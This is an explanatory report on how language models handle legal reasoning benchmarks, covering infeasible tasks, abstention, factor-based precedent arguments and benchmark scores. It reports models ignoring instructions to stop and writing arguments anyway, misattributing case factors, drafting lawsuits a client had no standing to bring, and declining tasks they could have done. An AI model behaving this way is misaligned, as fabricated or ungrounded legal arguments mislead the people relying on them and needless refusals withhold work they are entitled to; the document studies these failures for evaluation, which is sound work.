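# Reliability of language models on legal reasoning under constraints and impossible instructions

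## Legal tasks a model can and cannot complete

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to produce more text. Lawyers and people who represent themselves in court use these models to research the law and draft documents. Most tests of the models' legal reasoning use tasks that have a right answer. Some legal tasks cannot be answered because the material they require is missing or defective, and the right response is to say so.

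*Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on a task of this sort. Each model received the facts of a trade-secret dispute and two earlier cases, and was told to argue the dispute from those cases, or to stop if they had nothing in common with it. In one of the three tests, the earlier cases had nothing in common with the dispute, and most of the models wrote an argument anyway.

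### Arguing from cases and statutes

A precedent is an earlier decision that a lawyer relies on. *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (Ashley, 2026) describes the practice as using past cases to persuade a judge how to decide a similar one. Precedent matters most in common-law countries such as the United States. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) explains that in civil-law countries the legal code is the primary source of law and earlier decisions are not binding.

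Lawyers take from a precedent its holding, the legal point that the court decided. *LEGALBENCH*, a 2023 collection of legal test questions by Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, gives an example. Amy sues a company called BusinessMart in federal court, and the court has to know where the company has its "principal place of business". BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, runs a factory in Florida and has its chief executive and board in California. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the phrase means the place where a corporation's senior officers direct its activities. BusinessMart's principal place of business is therefore in California, regardless of its sales in Texas.

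A lawyer argues from a statute, a law passed by a legislature, by showing that the facts fit its words. For example, Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has enacted, covers sales of goods, meaning movable, tangible things. A bike is movable and tangible, so Article 2 governs Alice's sale of her bike to Bob for $50.

Lawyers usually respond to a precedent cited by the other side by drawing a distinction, a factual difference that makes the precedent a weaker guide to the present case. Suppose a plaintiff cites a trade-secret case that the plaintiff won against a defendant who had signed a nondisclosure agreement. If the present defendant signed nothing, its lawyer will point that out and ask the court not to follow the earlier result. Researchers who study such arguments describe each case as a set of factors, which are standard fact patterns that favour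 one side or the other. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) uses 26 factors for trade-secret law, including a signed nondisclosure agreement, which favours the plaintiff, and the plaintiff's disclosure of product information to outsiders, which favours the defendant.

### Five kinds of infeasible task

An infeasible task is one that nobody could do correctly with the material given. A legal task can be infeasible for at least five reasons.

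In the opening example, the two cases share no basis for an analogy. The plaintiff's only helpful fact is that it took good security measures, and the only precedent provided depended on an employee having been bribed.

A missing fact is probably the most familiar problem in practice. For example, a tenant might ask for the deadline to file a claim over repairs without giving her location or the date she notified the landlord. For a similar question, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) recommends explaining the common steps for requesting repairs and asking for the location and date before stating any deadline.

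When the facts in a case contradict each other, a model has no way to choose between them. For example, a tax file might list Alice as unmarried throughout 2017 on one page and as married to Bob that year on another. Her tax may well depend on which page is right. A model can calculate both figures correctly and still be unable to determine which one she owes, though it could give both and ask which page is right.

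Multiple-choice questions can have no correct option. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests models on such questions by asking them to choose the holding that a court relied on from a list that does not contain it.

The last kind of request rests on a false premise. For example, a user might ask why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when she joined the majority. A request to summarise a case that no court decided has the same defect.

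These categories, especially the first, are a little less clear-cut than they look. Any two trade-secret cases have something in common if they are described abstractly enough. Advocates exploit this. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes how a plaintiff can play down the absence of one factor by pointing to another that serves the same purpose. "Nothing in common" therefore has a definite meaning only once someone has fixed what counts as common ground. A list of factors does that but loses some realism.

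Unlike all five, a tightly constrained task has a correct answer, and the difficulty is in reaching it within explicit rules. For example, the plaintiff won a precedent whose factors were a nondisclosure agreement and security measures, which both favoured the plaintiff, and disclosure in negotiations, which favoured the defendant. In the present case the plaintiff again took security measures but also disclosed its information to outsiders, which favours the defendant. The model is asked to list the distinctions the defendant can draw under the rule in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*. Under that rule, the defendant can cite a factor that favours the plaintiff and appears only in the precedent, or one that favours the defendant and appears only in the present case.

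Exactly two factors qualify, the missing agreement and the disclosure to outsiders. The disclosure in negotiations is also a difference between the cases, but it doesn't qualify because it counted against the earlier plaintiff, who won anyway. A model that lists all three fails the task even though all three differences are real, and a model that declines to answer also fails.

### Abstention and its failures

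Abstention means declining to give the requested answer because the material does not support one. A bare refusal is often a poor way to abstain. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* grades a reply to the Ginsburg question that declines to discuss the matter without a case citation. The reply contains nothing false, but it fails because the user still wrongly believes that Ginsburg dissented.

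False abstention is declining a task that could have been done. A single reply can contain both correct and false abstention. If the model tells the tenant that it cannot give advice about housing law, it is right to withhold a deadline but wrong to withhold the general steps. A model's abstention rate, the share of infeasible tasks on which it abstains, means little on its own because a program that refuses every request would score 100%.

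When a model answers an infeasible task anyway, the answer can go wrong in several ways. Fabrication is stating a fact, case or quotation that does not exist in the source or in the world. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* calls a common-law document "completely invalid" if it cites a precedent that does not exist. That seems too strong, since the argument that relied on the invented case fails but the rest of a brief may still stand. Misrepresentation is citing a real authority for something it does not say. An example is citing *Hertz* for the claim that a company's principal place of business is where it sells the most goods. Checking that the case exists would not catch this error.

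An argument can be spurious even when every fact in it is true, if it lacks the basis it needs. Suppose the defendant in the precedent paid the plaintiff's employee to defect with the plaintiff's information, and the plaintiff won. In the present case nobody bribed anyone, but the plaintiff took concrete security measures. A model makes a spurious argument if it cites the bribery in the precedent and the security measures in the present case to conclude that the present plaintiff should win too.

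Each factual statement in that argument matches the file. The precedent is real, and the model reports its outcome correctly. The only error is the inference from the precedent, because nothing in the earlier case establishes what security measures are worth. The two cases merely concern the same area of law, which is not enough under the grading instructions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026): "Topical overlap alone is not support." A reviewer who checks facts and citations one at a time would pass the argument.

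### How ordinary benchmarks score a model

LegalBench, by Guha and colleagues, is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring. It has 162 tasks from 36 data sources, and legal professionals designed or contributed many of the tasks. It covers six types of reasoning. Four come from the way American lawyers describe their work: spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it, and reaching a conclusion. The other two are interpreting legal texts and recognising what a passage of argument does.

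Software does most of the scoring. In one task, the model answers Yes or No to whether a contract clause gives a party the right to audit the other's records, and software compares its response with a stored answer. Where one answer is much more common than the other, Guha and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each answer. If 90 of 100 clauses contain no audit right, a model that always answers No is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. A law-trained person graded by hand the explanations that models gave when applying a rule. In 2023 GPT-4, then the strongest of 20 models, averaged 89.9 on conclusions and 82.9 on issue-spotting, but 59.2 on recalling rules.

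Guha and colleagues included only questions with unambiguous answers, which they list as a limitation of the benchmark. A high score therefore doesn't show how often a model abstains when a question is infeasible, and that rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Two models that respond identically to every answerable question would get the same score, however many questions the test included, even if one made up answers to infeasible questions and the other abstained.

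Exact-match scoring also penalizes caution. On a Yes/No question, a blind guess earns half a point on average, while reporting that the answer is unclear earns nothing. A correct No does not count as abstention. Some LegalBench questions ask whether a rule exists in a given jurisdiction, which comes close to testing for a false premise, but the model is given No as an answer choice.

Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that scores on legal benchmarks give an upper bound on performance, because every such benchmark they know of presents facts that a legal expert has already organized, with irrelevant facts removed and the procedural position made clear. People who represent themselves bury facts, leave them out and bring mistaken legal beliefs to the conversation. From 2000 to 2019, 27% of US federal civil cases involved at least one self-represented litigant.

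There is at least a partial exception. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLAWBENCH*, built 850 questions on Chinese law with vague queries, emotional narratives and omitted facts put in deliberately. Legal experts wrote about 12,500 rubric items, each a specific point that a response should contain, with a maximum number of points. The score is the share of available points that the response earns:

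Scoring rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N)

Here, s is the number of points earned on an item, m is the maximum for that item, and N is the number of items. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, grades the responses. Its scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.86 on consultation questions and at about 0.7 on drafting.

The rubric for the 60 consultation questions gives a model points for asking about decisive facts that the client left out. This tests how models handle missing facts, but the score is not an abstention rate, because it doesn't report how often a model held back a conclusion until it had those facts. In the drafting questions, Shi and colleagues found a problem closer to accepting a false premise, which they call "blind compliance". Some models would draft a lawsuit for a client with no standing to sue, or for the wrong court, because the client had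 asked for one.

Every model also did worse when the task explicitly required the reasoning steps in a set order. Top models lost 6 to 8 points or more on the reasoning items. GPT-4o lost almost nothing, but its score was already so low that it could not have dropped much.

GPT-5.2 had the best overall score on PLawBench, 69.67%, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.76%. That lead is uncertain because Shi and colleagues report scores of 58.25 and 63.42 for GPT-5.2 on the two halves of the drafting task but an average of 68.58, which is higher than either.

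### Scores in late 2026

Models have little room left to improve on LegalBench itself. The model-evaluation company Vals AI keeps a running leaderboard, *LegalBench* (2026). On 13 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 88.30%. The top 26 models were within three and a half points of one another. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had 86.02%, so more than a year of new models has added about two and a half points.

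Models also do well on examinations. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports the first documented case of a model answering every question correctly on an officially disclosed Law School Admission Test. In *BenGER* (2026), the leading models score in the upper 60s out of 100 on German case problems, with pass rates above 90%, and the human participants score in the middle of the models' range. Judges' work appears harder for models. The five best models in *Magis-Bench* (2026) average between 6.18 and 6.97 out of 10 on magistrate-level tasks, and across all 23 models, scores are lowest for drafting civil sentences.

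The evidence is mixed on whether models do better on exam questions than on advising clients. Most strong models in *LexRubric* (2026) do better on judicial examination than on consultation. But on PLawBench, the leading models score higher on consultation than on case analysis. GPT-5.2, for example, scores 79.57 on consultation and 66.37 on case analysis. The two benchmarks use different rubrics, so the disagreement may reflect what each set of experts chose to give points for.

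Scores fall sharply when a response has to be complete. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models search case law and the web to answer questions about American law. A response passes only if it contains every element that the lawyers who wrote the rubric consider essential. The best model as of 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed on 55.77% of questions. Vals AI prefers this strict measure because a partly correct legal answer can seem sound while omitting a critical point.

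Models do worst on questions that require reconciling several authorities, passing 20.7% of them compared with 28.4% of all questions. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that lawyers still beat the AI tools in about a third of question categories, including distinguishing similar precedents and reconciling conflicting authorities.

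The gap between meeting individual criteria and completing whole tasks is widest in a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, in which models produce legal work from files. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (30 October 2026), Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.30% of the criteria and completes 27.08% of the tasks. A low failure rate on individual criteria can produce a gap this large. If a task had 35 independent criteria and a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them about 27% of the time.

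Harvey also removed 17 unsolvable criteria from this version of the benchmark. This is right for a test of ordinary work, since a criterion that nobody can satisfy only adds noise. But a test of abstention needs impossible items that are included deliberately and labelled as impossible.

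## Arguing from precedents that share nothing with the case

The factor lists in the test by Zhang and colleagues go back to HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley, one of the test's four authors, described in a 1990 book. HYPO compared trade-secret disputes along "dimensions", the forerunners of factors. The 26 factors in the test come from CATO, a program for teaching case-based argument that Ashley and Vincent Aleven built later. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* prints the whole list, numbered F1 to F27 with F9 vacant. Thirteen factors favour each side.

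Both programs needed people to read every case and code its factors by hand, which made them expensive. Ashley now calls such programs passé, but he thinks their argument templates can still be useful as prompts for language models.

This test uses the three-ply argument as its template, where a ply is one side's turn. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) lists this form of argument among the main contributions of HYPO-style reasoning. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used includes an example in which the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement and the plaintiff took security measures, among other facts. The plaintiff cites a precedent with the same two facts, in which the plaintiff won. The defendant answers that in the precedent an ex-employee had also brought development materials along, which did not happen here. The defendant then cites another case with an agreement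 and security measures, in which the defendant won. The plaintiff replies that the agreement in that case never specified what was confidential.

### One triple worked by hand

Each test item is a triple, made up of the current case and two precedents, one won by each side. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) defines a case as a pair (F, o), where F is the set of factors present and o is the winner. For the current case, o is unknown. Let F₀ be the factors of the current case, F₁ those of the precedent that the plaintiff won, and F₂ those of the precedent that the defendant won. Zhang and colleagues give two small examples, where P marks a factor that favours the plaintiff and D one that favours the defendant:

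| | Current case (F₀) | Plaintiff won (F₁) | Defendant won (F₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguable | F4 nondisclosure agreement (P); F5 agreement not specific (D); F23 waiver of confidentiality (D) | F2 bribed employee (P); F4 nondisclosure agreement (P); F16 could be reverse-engineered (D) | F2 bribed employee (P); F5 agreement not specific (D); F12 outsider disclosures restricted (P) |
| Infeasible | F6 security measures (P); F22 invasive techniques (P) | F1 disclosure in negotiations (D); F27 disclosure in a public forum (D) | F16 could be reverse-engineered (D); F24 obtainable elsewhere (D) |

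In the arguable triple, F₀ ∩ F₁ = {F4} and F₀ ∩ F₂ = {F5}. The plaintiff can cite an earlier case won by a plaintiff with a nondisclosure agreement, and the defendant can cite one won by a defendant where the agreement was just as unspecific.

In the infeasible triple, F₀ ∩ F₁ and F₀ ∩ F₂ are both empty. The first instruction in the prompt, marked as important, tells the model that if the cases have no common factor, it must say so and stop. Under that rule, a side can argue from a precedent exactly when the precedent shares at least one factor with the current case. Checking this only requires comparing two short lists, which takes no legal knowledge.

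The rule is slightly narrower than legal argument, because a precedent can support a reasonable argument without sharing a factor with the current case. In the infeasible example, the earlier plaintiff won even though both recorded factors favoured the defendant. The current plaintiff has two strengths and no recorded weakness, so she could argue that she has an even stronger claim to win.

Arguments from precedents that share nothing with the case probably didn't affect the scores. When the two cases share no factor, the argument works only if the precedent contains nothing that favours the plaintiff and the current case contains nothing that favours the defendant. The cases in the actual test had about 11 to 13 factors each, so the precedent would need nearly every pro-defendant factor on the list and the current case nearly every pro-plaintiff one. A generator that mixes factors from both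 sides would almost never produce such a pair.

### How the scores work

Zhang and colleagues generated 90 triples, 30 for each of three tests, and ran eight models on them in May 2025. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then read each argument and listed the factors that it attributed to each of the three cases. Let E₀, E₁ and E₂ be those lists. The first two scores compare them with the true factors:

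Hallucination accuracy = (1 − N_H / N_GT) × 100%

Factor recall = (N_U / N_GT) × 100%

Here, N_GT = |F₀| + |F₁| + |F₂|, so a factor that appears in two cases counts twice. N_H is the number of false attributions, |E₀ ∖ F₀| + |E₁ ∖ F₁| + |E₂ ∖ F₂|. N_U is the number of correct ones, |E₀ ∩ F₀| + |E₁ ∩ F₁| + |E₂ ∩ F₂|. The remaining score applies only to the infeasible triples:

Abstention ratio = (N_SA / N_TA) × 100%

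This is the abstention rate defined earlier, where N_SA is the number of triples on which the model abstains and N_TA is the number on which it should.

In the prompt's worked example, the current case has seven factors and the two precedents have five each, so N_GT is 17. The sample argument includes all 17 correctly and would score 100% on both measures. Suppose a model's argument leaves out two of them and adds one that isn't listed for the plaintiff's precedent, that the defendant knew the information was confidential. Recall is then 15/17, or 88%, and hallucination accuracy is 16/17, or 94%.

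A short argument can score well on hallucination accuracy even if half of it is false, because the metric divides false attributions by the number of factors in the file rather than the number of claims in the argument. In a triple with 36 factors, an argument that mentions only four and gets two of them wrong still scores 94%.

### What the eight models did

| Model | Accuracy, arguable | Recall, arguable | Accuracy, reordered | Recall, reordered | Accuracy, infeasible | Abstention rate |
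|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.64 | 85.22 | 97.36 | 76.61 | 99.16 | 86.67 |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 91.73 | 61.40 | 90.83 | 52.51 | 90.08 | 56.67 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 96.96 | 53.95 | 98.15 | 51.40 | 94.35 | 50.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.38 | 72.61 | 90.26 | 69.58 | 88.94 | 23.33 |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.36 | 77.51 | 97.83 | 74.62 | 91.55 | 3.33 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 96.45 | 69.47 | 97.21 | 63.77 | 86.69 | 0.00 |
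| GPT-4o-mini | 96.95 | 42.47 | 96.79 | 49.55 | 88.42 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.39 | 64.63 | 93.53 | 61.42 | 84.91 | 0.00 |

*All figures are percentages, from Zhang and colleagues. "Accuracy" means hallucination accuracy.*

On the arguable triples, every model had a hallucination accuracy above 91%. The models differed much more in how many of the available factors they mentioned, with GPT-4o at 85% and GPT-4o-mini at only 42%. In one argument, Llama-3-8B did not mention that an ex-employee had brought development materials along in both the current case and the precedent, a similarity that would have helped the plaintiff. GPT-4o's errors included attributing a factor to a precedent that lacked it.

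In the reordered test, the precedent in which the defendant had won came first, and the prompt didn't name the case that each side should cite, so models had to choose by looking at the outcomes. Hallucination accuracy changed by less than two and a half points for every model. Recall fell for seven of the eight models, by almost nine points for Qwen-QWQ-32B and GPT-4o, and rose for GPT-4o-mini.

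However, neither score measures whether a model chose the right precedent. A model arguing for the plaintiff could cite the case the defendant won without lowering either score, as long as it described the case's factors correctly. The test shows that most models wrote less complete arguments after the change, but not how often they cited a case that went against the side they were arguing for.

The models differed far more on the infeasible triples. The eight models abstained on 66 of 240 attempts in total. GPT-4o accounted for 26 of those, and three models never abstained. Llama-3-70B had the second-best recall on arguable triples but abstained only once in 30 attempts.

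### Two ways of failing to stop

GPT-4o failed to abstain on four triples. In the one Zhang and colleagues quote, it wrote that invasive techniques and deception were present in the current case and supported the plaintiff. Both statements are true, and they resemble a part of the prompt's worked example, where the plaintiff first names the factors shared with the precedent and then adds further strengths of the current case. But GPT-4o's argument was spurious, like the earlier bribery example, because no shared factor connected these statements to a precedent.

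A lawyer could honestly include those strengths in a brief, but they are an argument on the facts, and the task was to argue from an earlier decision.

The other failure involves a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Its written reasoning began with a plan to check for common factors and stop if there were none. It then produced an argument that falsely listed security measures and the defendant's knowledge of confidentiality as present in both the current case and the precedent, although the two cases shared no factors.

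Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow the instruction to stop, but the model may instead have compared the cases incorrectly. If it wrongly concluded that they shared two factors, it followed the rule given that conclusion. The paper quotes the statement of the rule but not the comparison that came after it, so the example doesn't show which error occurred. The difference matters in practice because a firmer instruction to stop would do little for a model that misreads the lists.

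They also write that arguments produced after a failure to abstain contain no misattributed facts. That can't be right in general, and their own DeepSeek example contradicts it. In an infeasible triple, any claim that both cases share a factor must be false. Only an argument that avoids such claims, as GPT-4o's did, can be entirely true.

All eight models had lower hallucination accuracy on infeasible triples than on arguable ones. Llama-3-8B never abstained and scored 84.91%. With about 36 factors in a triple, that score amounts to more than five false attributions per argument.

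GPT-4o's 99.16% seems to be an exception, but the 26 abstentions may account for much of it. A model that abstains attributes no factors to any case, so it makes no errors. The paper does not say whether abstentions count as perfect scores. If they do, GPT-4o's four failed arguments average about 94%, or roughly two false attributions each.

### How far the results can be trusted

Each test has only 30 triples, so the abstention rates are imprecise. If the triples are a fair sample of what the generator can produce, GPT-4o's 26 abstentions out of 30 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 95%. For the three models that never abstained, the upper limit is near 11%. The gap between GPT-4o and those three is much too large to be chance. The order in the middle of the table is less certain, since Qwen-QWQ-32B abstained 17 times and Llama-4-Maverick 15.

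The artificial cases are also odd in ways that small examples don't show. If the current case has 12 of the 26 factors, only 14 remain for the precedents. Two precedents with 12 factors each must then share at least ten with each other, yet the court decided them in opposite ways. The current case and either precedent together contain 24 of the 26 factors, so two closely related factors can easily be split between them. For example, disclosure to outsiders and disclosure in a public forum are separate factors on the list, though an advocate could call both of them disclosures. CATO arranged its factors in a hierarchy, which shows such links, but the models in this test had only the flat list.

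Models also had to use an exact phrase to abstain. Zhang and colleagues give that phrase in three slightly different versions and list using a variant as an error. They call such cases rare, so these errors probably didn't affect the rates much. The prompt may have had more influence, since its only worked example is a complete argument, not an abstention.

Using GPT-4.1 as the evaluator is another weakness, though perhaps a minor one. Zhang and colleagues say that spot checks showed high accuracy but give no error rate. Most factors are easy to find because the arguments use their standard names. Assigning them to the right case is harder, because an argument often mentions a factor to say that a case lacks it. An evaluator that missed the negation would wrongly record that the argument attributed the factor to that case. This could distort hallucination accuracy and recall, but it wouldn't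 affect the abstention rate if that depends only on the required phrase.

A more serious gap is that the results don't report how often each model wrongly abstained on arguable triples. Recall puts a rough limit on this rate if an abstention counts as zero recall. GPT-4o's 85% recall on arguable triples means it can't have wrongly abstained on more than about 15% of them. Llama-4-Maverick's 54% recall would allow a rate as high as 46%. Its low recall more likely comes from leaving factors out, but the published scores don't rule out that it abstains about half the time whether or not it should.

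### The same models under a different prompt

A companion experiment gives the best reason not to treat GPT-4o's 86.67% abstention rate as fixed. In *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, Zhang and Ashley (2025) tested four of the same models on 90 infeasible triples with about four to six factors per case. With a single standard prompt, GPT-4o abstained on none of the 90, even though shorter factor lists should make it easier to see that nothing matches. That result puts the upper limit on its abstention rate in this setting at about 4%. Llama-4-Maverick's rate fell from 50% to 5.56%, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Scout stayed at zero.

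The prompt and the scoring may explain part of this result. The prompt, as printed, told models to state clearly if they couldn't make a valid argument for a step. It gave no phrase to use, but the score counted only the output "TERMINATE", so a model that explained in plain English that neither precedent helped would have failed.

That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was often writing arguments. We can infer this from its hallucination accuracy on these triples, which was 87.63%, or nearly two false attributions per attempt with around 15 factors in a triple. Given a longer prompt that asked it to abstain where there was no basis, GPT-4o-mini claimed that the current case and the defendant's precedent shared disclosure to outsiders and disclosure in a public forum, although the current case had neither.

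That longer prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's abstention rate only to 17.78%, and GPT-4o still never abstained. Adding one model call to look for common ground and another to polish the argument brought GPT-4o only to 13.33%. Zhang and Ashley also gave the models triples in which the precedent assigned to each side had gone against that side. With the standard prompt, no model abstained on more than 1.11% of those. An abstention rate therefore depends on the prompt and scoring rule as well as the model, so a buyer can infer little from the model's name alone.

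People evaluated arguments of this kind before GPT-4.1 did, in a pilot by Gray, Zhang and Ashley that the University of Pittsburgh law school's publication list dates to March 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the human evaluators found that the models' three-ply arguments had a coherent structure but could have problems with factual grounding and with obeying constraints. The automated test measured both problems.

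Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the infeasible test with models released in 2026. All eight models in the original test predate GPT-5. Newer models may well do much better, since the task only requires comparing short lists, but that is a guess. The results are good evidence that capable models in mid-2025 often argued when told to stop, but they are weak evidence about current models.

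### When the cases arrive as prose

Lawyers get their cases as judgments, witness statements and emails, and someone has to find the factors in these documents before anyone can compare the cases. The experiment skips this step because its cases are already lists of factors.

Gray and three co-authors found in 2023 that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did somewhat worse than expert annotators at identifying factors in case texts. They concluded that the models could support human annotators but not replace them. Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) used models to draw up the list of factors itself from raw court opinions, with minimal human involvement. These factors predicted case outcomes with moderate success. More recently, Ashley reports that supportive prompting can lead models to identify both factors and their magnitudes, meaning how strongly each factor is present.

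*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* suggests that recognizing a factor in a clean passage is easy. It examined activations, the numbers a model computes while reading a text, in three small open models. For each of the 26 factors, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether a passage contained it. But the passages were two to four sentences long, and a model had written most of them to express a single factor. A classifier that used only words and word pairs did nearly as well. Real judgments mix many factors over many pages, and this result doesn't show that a model could separate them.

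A small error rate in extraction has a large effect on abstention. Suppose the current case has 12 factors, neither precedent shares any of them, and the person or program reading the precedents wrongly reports an absent factor 2% of the time. There are then 24 chances to report a false match. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. More than a third of infeasible triples would look arguable, and a model that followed the stopping rule perfectly would still write arguments for them.

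Two percent is not a pessimistic figure. People who checked a sample of the short passages in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* disagreed with the models' labels on 3 of 220, even though the passages were written to be clear.

Errors in the other direction cause false abstention. If the cases share only a nondisclosure agreement and the extractor misses it in one of them, the model will follow the rule correctly but decline a task it should have done. Someone who sees only the final answer can't distinguish this from a justified abstention.

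With prose, the reader also has to decide what two cases have in common, whereas a list of factors settles this in advance. A judgment might say that the plaintiff showed its designs to visitors at a trade fair, and a reader could record that as disclosure to outsiders, disclosure in a public forum, or both. The choice may determine whether the case shares anything with a precedent. Two competent lawyers could then disagree about whether the task is infeasible, and a test built from real cases would need a way to handle such disagreements.

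One alternative is to leave the earlier cases in prose instead of converting them into factors in advance. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, assigning a language model to each earlier case. The model first judged whether the factors of a new case covered the situation in the earlier one. If so, it identified which of those factors the earlier case contained. A formal procedure then combined the relevant cases to predict an outcome.

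They tested this on invented credit-card applications with ten possible factors, not on legal disputes. The method did better than putting all the cases into a single prompt only when the new application had many factors. It can discard an irrelevant precedent, which most of the models in the trade-secret test failed to do reliably. But it cannot abstain on the case as a whole. If every earlier case is irrelevant, it returns an outcome fixed in advance, such as rejecting the application.

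## Comparing cases under strict rules

Lawyers can nearly always find differences between a precedent and the current case, but it is harder to know which ones the other side can explain away. In October 2025, Li Zhang, Matthias Grabmair, Morgan Gray and Kevin Ashley turned that judgment into fixed rules in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* and tested whether models could apply them. Every question has one correct answer, which a program can calculate.

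### From differences to significant distinctions

In Task 1, the model must identify every distinction between a current case and a precedent. A distinction is either a factor that favors the precedent's winning side and appears only in the precedent, or a factor that favors the losing side and appears only in the current case.

Tasks 2 and 3 add CATO's hierarchy, a map of what each factor helps to prove. Factors support legal concerns, and concerns support broader legal issues. For example, security measures support the concern that the plaintiff tried to keep its information secret, which bears on whether the information was a trade secret. Each link is strong or weak, and a factor's support for a concern is strong only if every link between them is strong.

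An opposing factor blocks weak support if it is in the same case and has strong support on the same concern. Support is effective if it is strong, or if it is weak and nothing blocks it.

A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it gives effective support on some concern and the other case has no effective support for the same side on that concern. The opponent can downplay it if a different factor in the other case gives that side effective support. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent can't downplay it on any concern.

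Here is a small invented pair, with assumed strengths for the links. P and D again mark the side that each factor favours.

| Concern | Precedent (plaintiff won) | Current case |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts to maintain secrecy | Security measures (P, strong); waiver of confidentiality (D, weak) | No security measures (D, strong) |
| Questionable means | Deception (P, strong) | Invasive techniques (P, strong) |

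The three distinctions in task 1 are security measures, deception and the current plaintiff's lack of security measures. The waiver doesn't count because the earlier plaintiff won despite it, nor do the invasive techniques, because they help the current plaintiff.

Task 2 covers the distinctions one at a time. The defendant can emphasise the earlier plaintiff's security measures, since nothing in the current case shows that this plaintiff tried to keep its information secret. The plaintiff can downplay deception, because invasive techniques also show questionable means. The trickiest distinction is the lack of security measures, which the defendant can emphasise and the plaintiff cannot downplay. The waiver in the precedent seems to support the defendant on the same concern, which would let the plaintiff downplay the distinction, but this support is weak and the earlier plaintiff's security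 measures block it.

For task 3, the model receives only the cases and the hierarchy and must list all the significant distinctions. The correct list has two items, security measures and the lack of them. A model that failed to account for blocking would leave out the second and get the whole question wrong.

On any single concern, emphasising and downplaying a distinction are opposites. But many factors support more than one concern or issue, so overlooking one path can make an ordinary distinction look significant. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrongly decided that the current defendant's identical product was a significant distinction because it missed that invasive techniques in the precedent supported the same issue.

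### Why scores collapsed on the third task

The researchers generated 253 questions for each task, with four factors in each case. A symbolic solver, a program that applies the rules mechanically, supplied the correct answers. The prompts contained the definitions, a step-by-step procedure and a worked example. The prompts for tasks 2 and 3 also included the hierarchy as a text diagram. The models therefore needed almost no legal knowledge of their own.

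Five of the six models were reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The sixth was a version of Qwen3-235B without that training. All six scored 100% on task 1.

| Model | Task 2 accuracy | Task 3 accuracy | Task 2 tokens, right / wrong | Task 3 tokens, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09% | 23.32% | 3,081 / 4,456 | 6,126 / 7,355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77% | 21.74% | 2,977 / 2,951 | 7,371 / 6,896 |
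| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 78.66% | 33.99% | 9,246 / 10,872 | 15,393 / 16,134 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08% | 22.53% | 1,568 / 1,865 | 3,607 / 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82% | 11.46% | 5,088 / 5,250 | 15,263 / 15,290 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-reasoning | 30.04% | 0.00% | – | – |

*Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, in which a model reads and writes. The last two columns give the average number of reasoning tokens behind right and wrong answers.*

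Part of the drop in task 3 comes from the scoring. An answer earns a point only if its list matches the solver's exactly, so a model that gets three out of four distinctions right scores zero. The paper reports no partial credit, so it's unclear whether a typical wrong list was off by one factor or several. But exact matching can't explain the whole drop, because task 1 used it too and every model scored perfectly.

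Exact matching makes small errors compound. If a model judges each distinction correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n judgments in a list right with probability pⁿ. The pair of cases the researchers examined closely had four distinctions. With task 2 accuracy as p and four as n, the formula gives the reasoning version of Qwen3 an estimated task 3 score of 0.7866⁴, or 38%. Its actual score was 34%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimate is 18% and the actual score was 11%.

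The same calculation predicts a score of 72% for GPT-5, which scored 23%. For compounding alone to explain that score, each question would need about 18 distinctions, but two cases with four factors each can have at most eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would require about ten.

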